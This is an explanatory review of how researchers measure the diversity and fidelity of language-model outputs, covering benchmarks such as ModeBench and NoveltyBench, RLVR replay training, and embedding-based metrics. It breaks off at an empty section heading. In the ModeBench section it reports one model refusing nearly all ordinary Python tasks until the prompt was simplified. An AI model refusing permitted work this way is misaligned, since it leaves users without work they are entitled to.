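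The human advantage should be interpreted with some care, because a pool of human programs comes from many people, while a model's samples come from one distribution. A single programmer asked for 100 programs would probably repeat the same approach too. Combining three models' programs raised the effective number on the Codeforces problems from 1.72, the best single-model figure, to 1.92, but hardly changed it on the AtCoder problems.

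A larger study found a much wider gap. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) drew 50 C++ programs per problem from each of 24 models on 1,000 competition problems. They scored diversity with the Vendi score, which replaces the cluster shares in the exponential formula above with the eigenvalues of a pairwise similarity matrix, scaled to sum to one. The score ranges from 1, when all programs are identical, to the number of programs, when none resemble each other. Human programs averaged 14.27, and the highest-scoring model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 4.84.

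A Vendi score of 14 does not mean people used 14 algorithms, because the score also counts partial differences between programs. If every pair among 25 programs has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 9.2, although a judge that gives only yes-or-no answers might put all 25 in one cluster. The two studies also used different problems, but the graded similarities probably explain much of the difference between an effective number of 2 and a score of 14. Jangra and Muresan's similarity measure is approximate. When ranking pairs by similarity, it agreed with a panel of six language models about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

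The size of the gap also depends on how finely the rule divides solutions. Jangra and Muresan picked two human programs for each problem and labelled them by general approach (such as simulation), technique and data structure. They asked Gemma-4-31B, an open model, for ten programs, each different from its earlier ones, and checked how often the ten programs matched both human programs.

| The two human programs differ in | Gemma-4-31B matched both | Ten other human programs matched both |
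|---|---|---|
| General approach | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Technique | 37.9% | 59.0% |
| Data structure | 23.3% | 79.6% |

The model came close to the human pool on general approaches but fell far behind on data structures. Asking Gemma-4-31B for a different program each time also produced more variety than pooling ordinary samples from all 24 models, with a Vendi score of 8.83 compared with 6.69. The model could therefore produce much of the missing variety, but rarely did so under ordinary sampling.

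### Distinct@k and PCMD

d'Aliberti and colleagues define two measures that work with any rule for sameness. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, and let qᵢ be the share of correct samples that belong to mode i. A sample then belongs to mode i with probability p · qᵢ, so at least one of k independent samples does with probability 1 − (1 − p · qᵢ)^k. Adding this up over the modes gives the expected number of different correct solutions:

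distinct@k = Σᵢ [ 1 − (1 − p · qᵢ)^k ]

Distinct@k equals pass@k when there is only one mode. With more modes, distinct@k can rise to the number of modes, whereas the gain from pass@1 to pass@k can never exceed 1 − pass@1.

PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. Two correct samples both belong to mode i with probability qᵢ², so the chance that they belong to different modes is

PCMD = 1 − Σᵢ qᵢ²

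PCMD is 0 if all correct samples belong to one mode and 1 − 1/M if they are spread evenly over M modes. The quantity 1/(1 − PCMD) is another effective number of modes, and it equals M for an even spread.

In the colouring puzzle, the narrow and even models have the same pass@1 and the same gain, but the narrow model has a distinct@8 of 1.86 and a PCMD of 0.38, while the even model has 4.09 and 0.83. Dividing distinct@8 by the six valid colourings gives 0.31 for the narrow model and 0.68 for the even one, which is the average share of correct answers that eight samples would find. This share measures recall as coverage within a problem, with a fixed number of samples and equal weight for each mode.

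### When the two measures disagree

Distinct@k depends on accuracy and PCMD does not, so the two metrics can rank models in opposite orders. For example, they might disagree when comparing an accurate model with a balanced model on a problem with two solution modes.

| | Accurate model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a sample is correct (p) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Split of correct samples between modes | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
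| Pass@8 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Distinct@8 | 1.53 | 0.67 |
| PCMD | 0.18 | 0.50 |

For the accurate model, distinct@8 is (1 − 0.19⁸) + (1 − 0.91⁸) = 1.00 + 0.53 = 1.53. For the balanced model, it is 2 × (1 − 0.95⁸) = 0.67. The accurate model has the higher distinct@k at every k because it gives even its rarer solution in 9% of samples, while the balanced model gives each of its solutions in only 5%.

PCMD measures how the correct samples divide among different solutions, without counting failures. Four correct samples would contain 1.88 different solutions on average from the balanced model and 1.34 from the accurate model. But the balanced model needs about 40 attempts to produce four correct samples, while the accurate model needs between four and five. Distinct@k is therefore the better measure for someone paying for each sample, and PCMD is better for a researcher who wants to know whether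 training has narrowed a model's correct answers.

d'Aliberti and colleagues sometimes subtract pass@k from distinct@k to count the modes beyond the first. This doesn't remove the influence of accuracy. The difference is 0.53 for the accurate model and 0.10 for the balanced one, so the order stays the same as for distinct@8.

The drawback of PCMD is that it needs correct samples. If c samples are correct and cᵢ of them belong to mode i, its unbiased estimate is

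1 − Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / ( c(c − 1) )

which divides by zero when c is 0 or 1. If seven of eight correct samples share a mode and the other stands alone, the estimate is 1 − 42/56 = 0.25. A model that never solves the problem has no distribution over correct answers at all, so its PCMD is undefined, while its distinct@k is simply 0.

With eight samples, the balanced model gets two or more correct only 19% of the time. On a benchmark of 128 such problems, about 24 would provide an estimate. d'Aliberti and colleagues regard an average as well supported only if it covers at least 30 problems, and they omit averages over fewer than five. They also warn that most of their comparisons average each model over the problems for which it has enough correct samples. PCMD can therefore differ between two models partly because their averages cover different problems.

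### ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built a benchmark called ModeBench around these measures. It has five kinds of task, each at five levels of difficulty, with 384 training problems and 128 test problems per level. The last column gives the average number of modes that they had listed for each test problem at the easiest level. For some tasks, more may exist.

| Task | What the model must produce | Two correct answers are the same mode if they | Known modes |
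|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the uncoloured points of a network | Use the same colour for every point | 6.3 |
| Countdown | A sum that reaches a target from given numbers | Differ only in the order of added or multiplied terms | 4.5 |
| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | Return the same four divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | A sequence of allowed steps that solves an equation | Pass through the same intermediate equations | 5.0 |
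| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits | Use the same set of ingredients | 18.2 |

They tested seven commercial or hosted models on the first three levels, with eight samples per problem, and several families of small open models on all five levels. The hosted models answered 99.1% of questions correctly but had an average PCMD of 0.23. Among the open models with fewer than two billion parameters, the most diverse had a PCMD of 0.57 but answered only 27% correctly. This difference resembles the one between the accurate model and the balanced one. The hosted models' PCMD scores were equivalent to having between 1.17 (Claude Opus 5) and 1.47 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) equally common modes.

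On the 128 graph-colouring problems at Level 3, all 1,024 samples from GPT-5.6 Sol were correct, but the eight samples for each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. Two correct samples for the same problem gave the same colouring 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the model had chosen uniformly among the valid colourings.

Drawing more samples helped little. With 512 samples per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.72 colourings at Level 3. On the Python tasks, it found about 1.7% of the known solutions at Level 1 and 0.4% at Level 3. PantryPlan was the exception, with 5 to 7 of about 17 known ingredient sets found, and doubling the number of samples from 256 to 512 still added more than half a set.

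The Python figures overstate mode collapse. One problem in the benchmark asks for a function that returns a divisor, other than 1 and the number itself, of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93. The number 18 has four such divisors and the others have two each, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes. A natural function would return the smallest divisor every time, giving 2, 2, 7 and 3. A function could return 9, 2, 13 and 3 by listing the four cases separately, but a user would rarely want it. The colouring results are stronger evidence of mode collapse because no valid colouring is such an obvious default.

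The wording of the prompt also caused some of the concentration in MathIR solutions. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed some guidance about how to solve the equations, the number of different solutions among eight correct samples from GPT-5.6 Sol rose by about 0.87 at both Level 2 and Level 3.

Distinct@k is especially sensitive to prompts that prevent the model from answering. Claude Opus 5 refused 1,021 of 1,024 requests on the Level 2 Python tasks, and its distinct@8 was 0.02. With a simpler prompt it refused none, and its distinct@8 rose to 1.38. The increase came mainly from stopping the refusals rather than from making the solutions more varied, but the two distinct@8 figures alone don't show this.

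### Training and replay

d'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench to test what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does to the spread of correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of RLVR on each of the five tasks, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way, and after one version of the training it did so for as few as 22. Whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model cannot is a separate dispute.

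Their explanation is that every correct answer earns the same reward, but the model can learn only from answers it samples. A mode that starts out slightly more likely is sampled and reinforced more often, which makes it more likely still, while rare modes receive little reinforcement. If a model gives some solution once in a thousand samples, a batch of 16 samples contains it only about 1.6% of the time.

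Their remedy is to store the first correct example of each mode and keep training on it. For each training problem, a buffer holds up to 16 examples, one per mode. Alongside the ordinary update, the training adds a loss that falls as the model gives the stored examples higher probability:

L = −(1/|B|) · Σₑ log Q(e) / |e|

Here B is the set of stored examples, Q(e) is the probability the model assigns to example e, and |e| is its length in tokens. Every mode in the buffer has the same weight, no matter how often the model found it.

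Re:Dr and Re:Max add replay to two RLVR methods, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL respectively. Dr.GRPO rewards each answer by how much it beats the average of its batch, and MaxRL gives correct answers more weight when they are rare. The table shows how much replay changed the results on Level 1, averaged over tasks.

| Model | Pass@8, Re:Dr vs Dr.GRPO | PCMD, Re:Dr vs Dr.GRPO | Pass@8, Re:Max vs MaxRL | PCMD, Re:Max vs MaxRL |
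|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.34 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +0.44 | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.28 | +0.13 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Replay raised pass@8 and PCMD for every model, but part of the rise in pass@8 occurred because replay can use stored examples when Dr.GRPO has no training signal. Dr.GRPO provides no signal when a batch's answers are all correct or all wrong, and for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the Python tasks, only 1.5% of batches contained both correct and wrong answers. In the six comparisons where the model could already solve some problems and at least 10% of batches were mixed, Re:Dr still improved pass@8 by 0.25 and PCMD by 0.14.

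D'Aliberti and colleagues also separated the effect of storing solutions from that of weighting them equally. When they weighted each stored mode by how often the model found it instead of equally, Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 0.32 fewer extra modes per problem in eight samples, while pass@8 changed by only 0.01 (about ±0.13). Equal weighting therefore increased variety without measurably changing the number of problems solved.

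An older technique, which penalises the model for moving away from its base model, preserved variety better than replay on PantryPlan, where the base model was already very diverse. With the strongest penalty, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for Re:Dr. On MathIR, the same penalty cut pass@8 to 0.21, while Re:Dr reached 0.82.

The Python result also depends on which answers count as the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with a looser rule that merges a divisor with its partner, so returning 2 or 9 for 18 counts as the same choice. Under this rule, Re:Dr's advantage over Dr.GRPO in distinct@8 fell from 0.43 to 0.08 at Level 2 and from 0.42 to zero at Level 3. With a more neutral prompt, the advantage under the looser rule was 0.56 and 0.50 at the two levels. Replay may therefore still have increased variety, but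 the size of the effect varies with both the prompt and the rule.

### When another solution is useful

d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge that a count of modes says nothing about what the extra solutions are worth. A second solution can pass the verifier and still be slower, riskier or more expensive than the first. They also wrote the benchmark's problems themselves, with a mode label built into each verifier, and most real tasks have no such label. When they tried replay on 21 human-written Codeforces problems, it raised the share of correct training samples by 1.4 percentage points. The gain they report there is in correctness, not in the number of modes.

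Replay also cannot keep a solution that the model never finds. Training visits each problem eight times and draws 16 samples each time. Even if a solution kept a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each sample, training would miss it about 88% of the time.

They tested one situation in which variety clearly helps, when a problem changes after the model has answered it. They withdrew an option, such as an ingredient or a colour, and checked whether any of the answers still worked. To separate variety from accuracy, they compared models after the same number of correct answers. With four correct answers each, Re:Dr had an answer that still worked more often than Dr.GRPO, by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and about 10 on PantryPlan. The gap was only 0.1 points on MathIR, where replay had added almost no variety. When they withdrew two options at once, Re:Max did 5 points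 worse than MaxRL on Countdown but better on the other four tasks.

A second snack suggestion, without nuts, would help someone who discovers that a guest is allergic to them. A programmer usually needs only one working function, but variety matters when several programs run in parallel to guard against errors, because copies of one program share its bugs. Jangra and Muresan add that people who learn from generated code may encounter a narrower range of algorithms.

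Each of these uses needs a different rule for when two solutions count as the same. The host cares about the ingredients, not the quantities. A programmer looking for a faster function cares about the algorithm, even if every version returns the same output. Under the programmer's rule, two programs that use different algorithms but call the same faulty library would count as distinct, yet having both would not protect against that fault.

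## Fidelity and diversity in open-ended text

Researchers can count a model's distinct correct solutions if they have a verifier and a rule for when two solutions are the same. Stories and metaphors have no verifier, so measures of their fidelity and diversity use either the samples alone or a comparison with human writing.

### Repeated words

The simplest measure, distinct-n, counts n-grams, which are sequences of n words:

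distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

"The cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" contain ten adjacent word pairs between them, six of them distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.6. The score tends to fall as a batch of text grows, because common phrases recur, so comparing models requires batches of equal size.

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, introduced Self-BLEU. It reuses BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a sentence's n-grams also occur in a set of reference sentences. In Self-BLEU, the rest of the batch S serves as the reference for each generated sentence s:

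Self-BLEU = (1/|S|) · Σₛ BLEU(s, S without s)

A batch of identical sentences scores 1, and a lower score means more variety. This measure also depends on batch size, since a sentence in a larger batch has more chances of a match. Computing time grows with the square of the number of samples, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) calls impractical for large collections.

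Zhu and colleagues trained several text generators on 10,000 image captions. LeakGAN, a generative adversarial network, produced the captions closest to held-out human ones, with a BLEU-4 score (which counts matching sequences of up to four words) of 0.355, compared with 0.305 for an ordinary language model. But LeakGAN's captions were also the most similar to one another, with a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.848, while the ordinary model's were the least similar, at 0.583. Later researchers disagreed about how reliable Self-BLEU is, and *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, cites work in which it failed to detect mode collapse.

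Self-BLEU and distinct-n measure only wording. Ten paraphrases of one joke can score as varied, while ten different jokes that all begin "Why did the" score lower because they share those words. Random words get a perfect Self-BLEU score and also do well on distinct-n. If a program drew 100 strings of 20 words at random from a vocabulary of 5,000, the batch would contain 1,900 pairs of adjacent words. In more than nine batches out of ten, no pair would occur twice, so distinct-2 would be 1.

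### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Jangra and Muresan applied to generated programs, lets the user decide what counts as similar. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it for any table of similarities between n samples, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With λ₁ to λₙ as the eigenvalues of the table divided by n,

Vendi = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

For two samples with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the samples are unrelated, 1 if they are identical and 1.75 if s is 0.5.

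Averaging the dissimilarity of all pairs is simpler than computing the Vendi score, but the average changes little once samples are fairly varied. When the number of equally common, unrelated kinds of output doubles from four to eight, the average rises from 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles from 4 to 8. The average can also hide duplicates. Friedman and Dieng compared several generators of molecules, and one of them was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity because its molecules were mostly unlike each other. It had the lowest Vendi score because its output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules.

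The measured diversity depends on the similarity function. Friedman and Dieng compared image captions by their shared n-grams. Five human captions of one picture scored 4.88 on average, close to the maximum of 5. A similarity function based on meaning would probably have given a much lower score, since all five described the same scene.

The formula can also give more or less weight to rare outputs. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises it to a family with an order q:

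Vendi of order q = ( Σᵢ λᵢ^q )^(1/(1 − q))

The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. If 90% of a model's answers are the same and ten other, unrelated answers take 1% each, the score is 9.1 at q = 0.1, 1.74 at q = 1 and 1.11 as q goes to infinity. The paper recommends a low order for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A score of 9.1 is misleading for a user who will see only a few samples, because most of the ten rare answers are unlikely to appear.

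Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can get a high Vendi score and advise using the score with a quality measure. Their image experiments also show that a model can have better coverage but less diversity than another. Of three generators of cat pictures, the one with the highest recall against real photographs (0.52) had the lowest Vendi score (13.09).

### Counting useful alternatives

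*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures variety and quality together, using 1,100 prompts that people would answer in many different ways. The researchers wrote 100 of the prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. A model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

Zhang and colleagues count two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names does not count as new. They labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. Software then goes through the ten answers in order, compares each with a random member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. The distinct score is the number of groups. Unlike distinct@k, it counts bad answers too.

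The utility score adds quality. It assumes that a user who has read one answer asks for another with probability r, set at 0.8, and that a repeated answer is worth nothing:

utility = (1 − r)/(1 − r^k) · Σᵢ r^(i − 1) · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and uᵢ is the quality score from 1 to 10 that a reward model gives the answer. With ten samples, a model that repeats one perfect answer scores 2.24, and one that gives ten different perfect answers scores 10.

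The results below describe models available in early 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

| Model | Distinct (out of 10) | Utility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Smaller models generally gave more varied answers than larger ones in the same family. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of all 20 models, but its utility was lower than that of GPT-4o, which gave fewer than half as many, because utility also includes a quality term.

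The classifier limits how precisely one can read these scores. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 held-out pairs according to the paper's main text, and on 71% according to its appendix. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 20% of the time, independently for each comparison, ten paraphrases of a single answer would score about 2.0 on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.76 suggests the classifier did better than that on Sonnet's answers, but scores around 2 may still be close to the lowest the method can give.

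Eight members of the research team each answered the 100 hand-written prompts as a human comparison. As a group, they gave more varied answers than most models, though Zhang and colleagues regard this as a low estimate of human variety because all eight worked or studied at the same institution. Three models roughly matched the group's variety when they could see their previous answers and had to give a different one, but paraphrasing the prompt or asking for unique answers helped little. As with human programs, the comparison is between a group of people and one model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that one person would probably recommend the same car every time.

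Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluation code, re-ran NoveltyBench on GPT-4o mini in December 2025 and got a distinct score of 2.62, close to the paper's 2.65. Utility was 3.55 instead of 3.11, which the maintainers attribute to a different reward model. The NoveltyBench leaderboard lists a distinct score of 3.65 for the same model, and every distinct score there is exactly 1 higher than in the paper. Comparing a leaderboard score with one from the paper would therefore introduce an error of one distinct answer.

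In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 3.09 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which rose to 4.48 when they gave the model a network of ideas built from web searches on random nouns. A version of Llama 3.1 trained for creativity scored 7.35. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), which introduced that training, used only the 100 hand-written prompts, so the 7.35 may not be comparable with the other scores. But the choice of prompts probably explains little of the gap, since GPT-4o mini scored 2.86 on the hand-written prompts and 2.59 on the rest in the Inspect Evals run.

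### How similar should two answers be?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The paper also treats high similarity between embeddings as a sign of convergence. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to have similar lists.

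In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The answers were therefore highly concentrated around one idea, with many rarer alternatives.

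The effective number of metaphors, the measure that Lee and colleagues used for algorithms, was 6.23. Most of that came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, the effective number was 1.86, even though 85.1% of them used the river. Because 1.86 looks like two equally common metaphors, an effective number should appear next to the share of the most common answer.

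Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the similarity between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold that *Artificial Hivemind* had used for convergence. Pairs of answers to different prompts, the original baseline, had a median of about 0.11. Much of the measured similarity therefore came from answering the same prompt in a similar style. Same-prompt pairs in the original data still exceeded the threshold two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained.

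How much of this similarity is excessive depends on how similar people's answers would be, and neither paper collected answers from people. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) describes a design that could provide this comparison. It requests one creative product at a time from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50 times per task, to match how its human participants produced theirs.

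### MAUVE, a single score against human text

With a collection of human text as the reference D, a measure can penalise random words. The best-known example is MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021). The software converts both collections into embeddings, sorts the embeddings into shared clusters, and records what share of each collection falls into each cluster. It then mixes the two distributions in every proportion w between 0 and 1 and measures how far each is from the mixture:

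R_w = w · D + (1 − w) · Q  
a(w) = exp( −KL(Q ‖ R_w) )  
b(w) = exp( −KL(D ‖ R_w) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The points (a, b) trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it, which is 1 when the distributions are identical.

Le Bronnec and colleagues tested MAUVE in 2024 with news articles from the AG News dataset. Their reference set contained World and Sport articles. One simulated model produced only World articles, so it missed half the reference set. Another produced World, Sport, Business and Science/Technology articles in equal numbers, so half its output was off topic. MAUVE gave the two almost the same score.

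This happens because exchanging D and Q swaps a and b, which reflects the curve but leaves the area unchanged. If each topic forms one cluster, the World-only model covers half the reference, just as the reference covers half of the four-topic model, so MAUVE gives both models the same score. Support precision and recall would be 1 and 0.5 for the World-only model, and 0.5 and 1 for the four-topic model.

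### Precision and recall from nearest neighbours

Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore adapted the method that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had developed for images. It has four steps.

1. Take N texts from the reference and N from the model, and compute an embedding of each with GPT-2 Large, an older open language model.
2. Compress all the embeddings together with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most, and keep enough directions to preserve 90% of the variance.
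3. Around each reference text, draw a ball that reaches to its m-th nearest neighbour among the reference texts. The union of these balls is the estimated support of the reference. Do the same for the model's texts.
4. Precision is the share of the model's texts that fall inside the reference's support, and recall is the share of reference texts that fall inside the model's.

They used N = 4,000 and m = 4. In their tests, both scores levelled off at about 3,000 texts. Raising m makes every ball bigger and pushes both scores towards 1, so scores computed with different values of m are not comparable.

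The experiments applied the method to models from 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Pythia. In the main experiment, each model continued the first ten words of random web articles, and the reference was human web text. The chat models, which had extra training to follow instructions, had higher precision and lower recall than the pre-trained versions. MAUVE showed no clear difference between the two groups. Comparisons across families are less reliable because Llama 2 ran at a temperature of 0.6 and Pythia at 1.0.

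Larger models had higher recall in the web-text experiment but were less varied in NoveltyBench. These results are compatible because NoveltyBench draws ten answers to one prompt, while the web-text experiment pools continuations of many different openings. A model with only one continuation for each opening could still cover much of the reference, because the openings themselves vary. High recall in that experiment therefore doesn't mean that a user who asks the same question twice will get two different answers.

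In another experiment, the models wrote biographies, with 6,637 introductions from highly rated Wikipedia articles as the reference. Adding example biographies to the prompt raised the precision of all models and the recall of chat models, up to a point. The chat models' narrow range of output was therefore partly due to the short prompt.

The method can also compare two models when no human reference exists. On 50 creative writing tasks, with Llama 2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. It seldom wrote anything outside the larger model's range but didn't cover all of it.

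To check that the scores agree with readers' judgements, Le Bronnec and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in place of human raters. It rated the biographies for coherence, insight and resemblance to Wikipedia, and judged whether the texts in each batch of ten differed from one another. Precision correlated with its quality ratings and recall with its diversity ratings, but this is weak support for the scores. Le Bronnec and colleagues left the chat models out of the quality comparison because GPT-3.5 rated them all highly, so the check did not cover the models that users mostly talk to. The diversity prompt also asked for a "similarity score" in which 1 meant that the texts were all different, which a model could easily misread as its opposite. They describe this as a mock evaluation and call for a comparison with real readers.

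### Outliers, embeddings and sampling noise

A single unusual text can distort the nearest-neighbour scores. Suppose embeddings are points on a line, with m = 2. The reference texts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and the model's texts at 10, 25 and 30. The reference text at 20 is so far from the others that its ball runs from 2 to 38 and contains all three of the model's texts, so precision is 1. The model's text at 10 has a ball from −10 to 30, which contains all five reference texts, so recall is also 1. Yet the model has produced nothing near 0 to 3, where most of the reference texts lie.

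Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). Both draw balls only around reference texts, since a model's output is more likely to contain strays:

density = (1/(m · N_Q)) · Σ (number of reference balls that contain each model text)  
coverage = share of reference balls that contain at least one model text

N_Q is the number of model texts. In the example, each model text lies in one ball, so density is 3/(2 × 3) = 0.5. Only one of the five reference balls contains a model text, so coverage is 0.2. Density is higher when model texts lie where reference texts are crowded, and coverage no longer depends on the size of the model's own balls.

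If the model matches the reference distribution exactly, the average density is 1. A reference ball contains no model texts only if the m texts nearest to its centre, out of both collections together, all come from the reference. With two large collections of equal size, the chance of this is 1/2^m, so the average coverage is 1 − 1/2^m, or about 0.94 for m = 4. Since even a perfect model's average coverage is below 1 and depends on m, a coverage score is hard to interpret without knowing m.

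Density can exceed 1, because a generated text in a crowded part of the reference collection falls inside many balls. Such texts can compensate for others that lie far from the reference collection. Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage, introduced in 2025, limit how much any one text can contribute. Clipped Density also limits the radius of the largest balls. Both scores are calibrated to fall linearly as bad samples replace good ones, so a score of 0.8 can mean that 80% of the samples are good.

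Even with these changes, the scores depend on the embedding model. Le Bronnec and colleagues recomputed the biography scores with five other embedding models. With GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the original, both precision and recall correlated at 0.99 with the original scores. With BART, which has a different architecture, the correlations were 0.70 for precision and 0.77 for recall, low enough for some language models to change rank. A text counts as precise if its embedding lies near those of human text, and the time metaphors show that embeddings depend strongly on topic and style.

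The choice of reference texts also adds noise. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that precision had a standard deviation of 0.005 when they drew new samples from the model and 0.024 when they drew new reference texts. They recommend using the same reference set for every model in a comparison. This makes the ranking steadier, but the absolute precision still depends on which human texts are in the set.

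### Fidelity and diversity as transport costs

*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) bases its scores on optimal transport instead of balls. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement, measured as the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance, W.

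They first summarise each collection as a set of points with weights, for example the centres of clusters of embeddings. Let the model's points be xᵢ with weights aᵢ, and the reference's points yⱼ. The cost of moving each model point to its nearest reference point is

c = Σᵢ aᵢ · minⱼ d(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where d is the distance between two points. This cheap plan may leave some reference points with too much sand and others with none. The full cost W, which requires every reference point to receive its proper weight, is therefore at least c. With s as the average distance between two random draws from the reference, the scores are

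fidelity = exp( −c / s )  
diversity = exp( −(W − c) / s )

Their product is exp(−W/s), so they split one overall distance into a part that measures straying from the reference and a part that measures uneven coverage of it. Diversity as Wang and colleagues define it therefore depends on the reference, which makes it close to coverage.

The AG News case shows the difference from MAUVE. Suppose each topic is one point and any two topics are a distance of 1 apart. The reference is half World and half Sport, so s is 0.5.

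| Output | c | W | Fidelity | Diversity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World and Sport | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| World only | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All four topics | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The two faulty outputs have the same product and almost the same MAUVE score, but their separate scores show which fault each one has.

Unlike support recall, the diversity score depends on how probability is spread. In the colouring puzzle, if the distance between any two different answers is 1, the narrow and even models both have a fidelity of 0.79, but the narrow model has a diversity score of 0.57 and the even model has a score of 1. Wang and colleagues note that the nearest-neighbour estimates also respond to uneven probability in practice. On their Wikipedia data, the two methods gave similar results.

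The diversity score can be badly wrong when fidelity is low. If a model always outputs the same wrong colouring, at a distance of 1 from every valid one, then c and W are both 1. The gap between them is zero, so the model's diversity is 1 even though it covers nothing. With real embeddings the distances would not be exactly equal, but a model that repeats one text far from the whole reference could still have a diversity near 1. Diversity is therefore meaningful only when fidelity is high.

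Wang and colleagues tested on texts whose variety they controlled. They took academic papers and Wikipedia articles from M2D2, a dataset sorted by subject, and formed ten collections of ten random categories each. Half the texts in each category went into the reference. From the other half they built ten nested subsets, ranging from one category to all ten. Diversity should rise as categories are added, while fidelity should stay flat because every text belongs to a category in the reference.

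Diversity rose in all ten collections, by between 0.013 and 0.025 for each added category. Fidelity showed no statistically significant trend in eight collections and a small rise in the other two. A further test replaced the categories one at a time with unrelated ones, such as physics, philosophy and art in place of computer science, to check that fidelity could fall. It fell by just under 0.01 per category. At that rate, replacing all ten would lower it by only about 0.1, even though none of the texts would then be on the reference's subjects. Fidelity therefore moves in the right direction, but a collection on the wrong topics may still score high.

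In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues studied training data. GSM8K has about 7,400 school mathematics problems for training, and they asked GPT-4.1 to write variants of 0.1% to 10% of them. All seven resulting datasets were about the same size, so the one with the fewest original problems had 999 variants of each, and the one with the most had nine. Newer GPT models wrote the solutions and repaired problems whose answers were not positive whole numbers. The reference was a dataset with one variant of every training problem, because using the original human-written problems would have mixed differences in style with differences in variety.

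The embeddings of these problems did not form clear clusters, so the team computed the scores from the individual texts. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on each dataset and tested it on GSM8K's held-out problems. The diversity score correlated with test accuracy at 0.973. The correlation for fidelity was −0.670, which was not statistically significant with only seven datasets.

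The high correlation shows that the score can rank datasets by variety even where clustering finds no structure. It is less clear that the score predicts usefulness in general, because the seven datasets were designed to differ only in the number of original problems behind them, and that number would have ranked them just as well. A harder test would compare datasets made by different methods, whose variety nobody knows in advance.

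## How temperature and training losses move a model between precision and recall

Raising the temperature makes a model's samples more varied, but Verine and colleagues argue that it often fails to increase coverage. The softmax gives every token some probability, even though only a small part of the vocabulary can sensibly come next at most points in a text. A higher temperature moves probability from the most likely tokens to all the others, most of which are wrong.

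### The argument from sparsity

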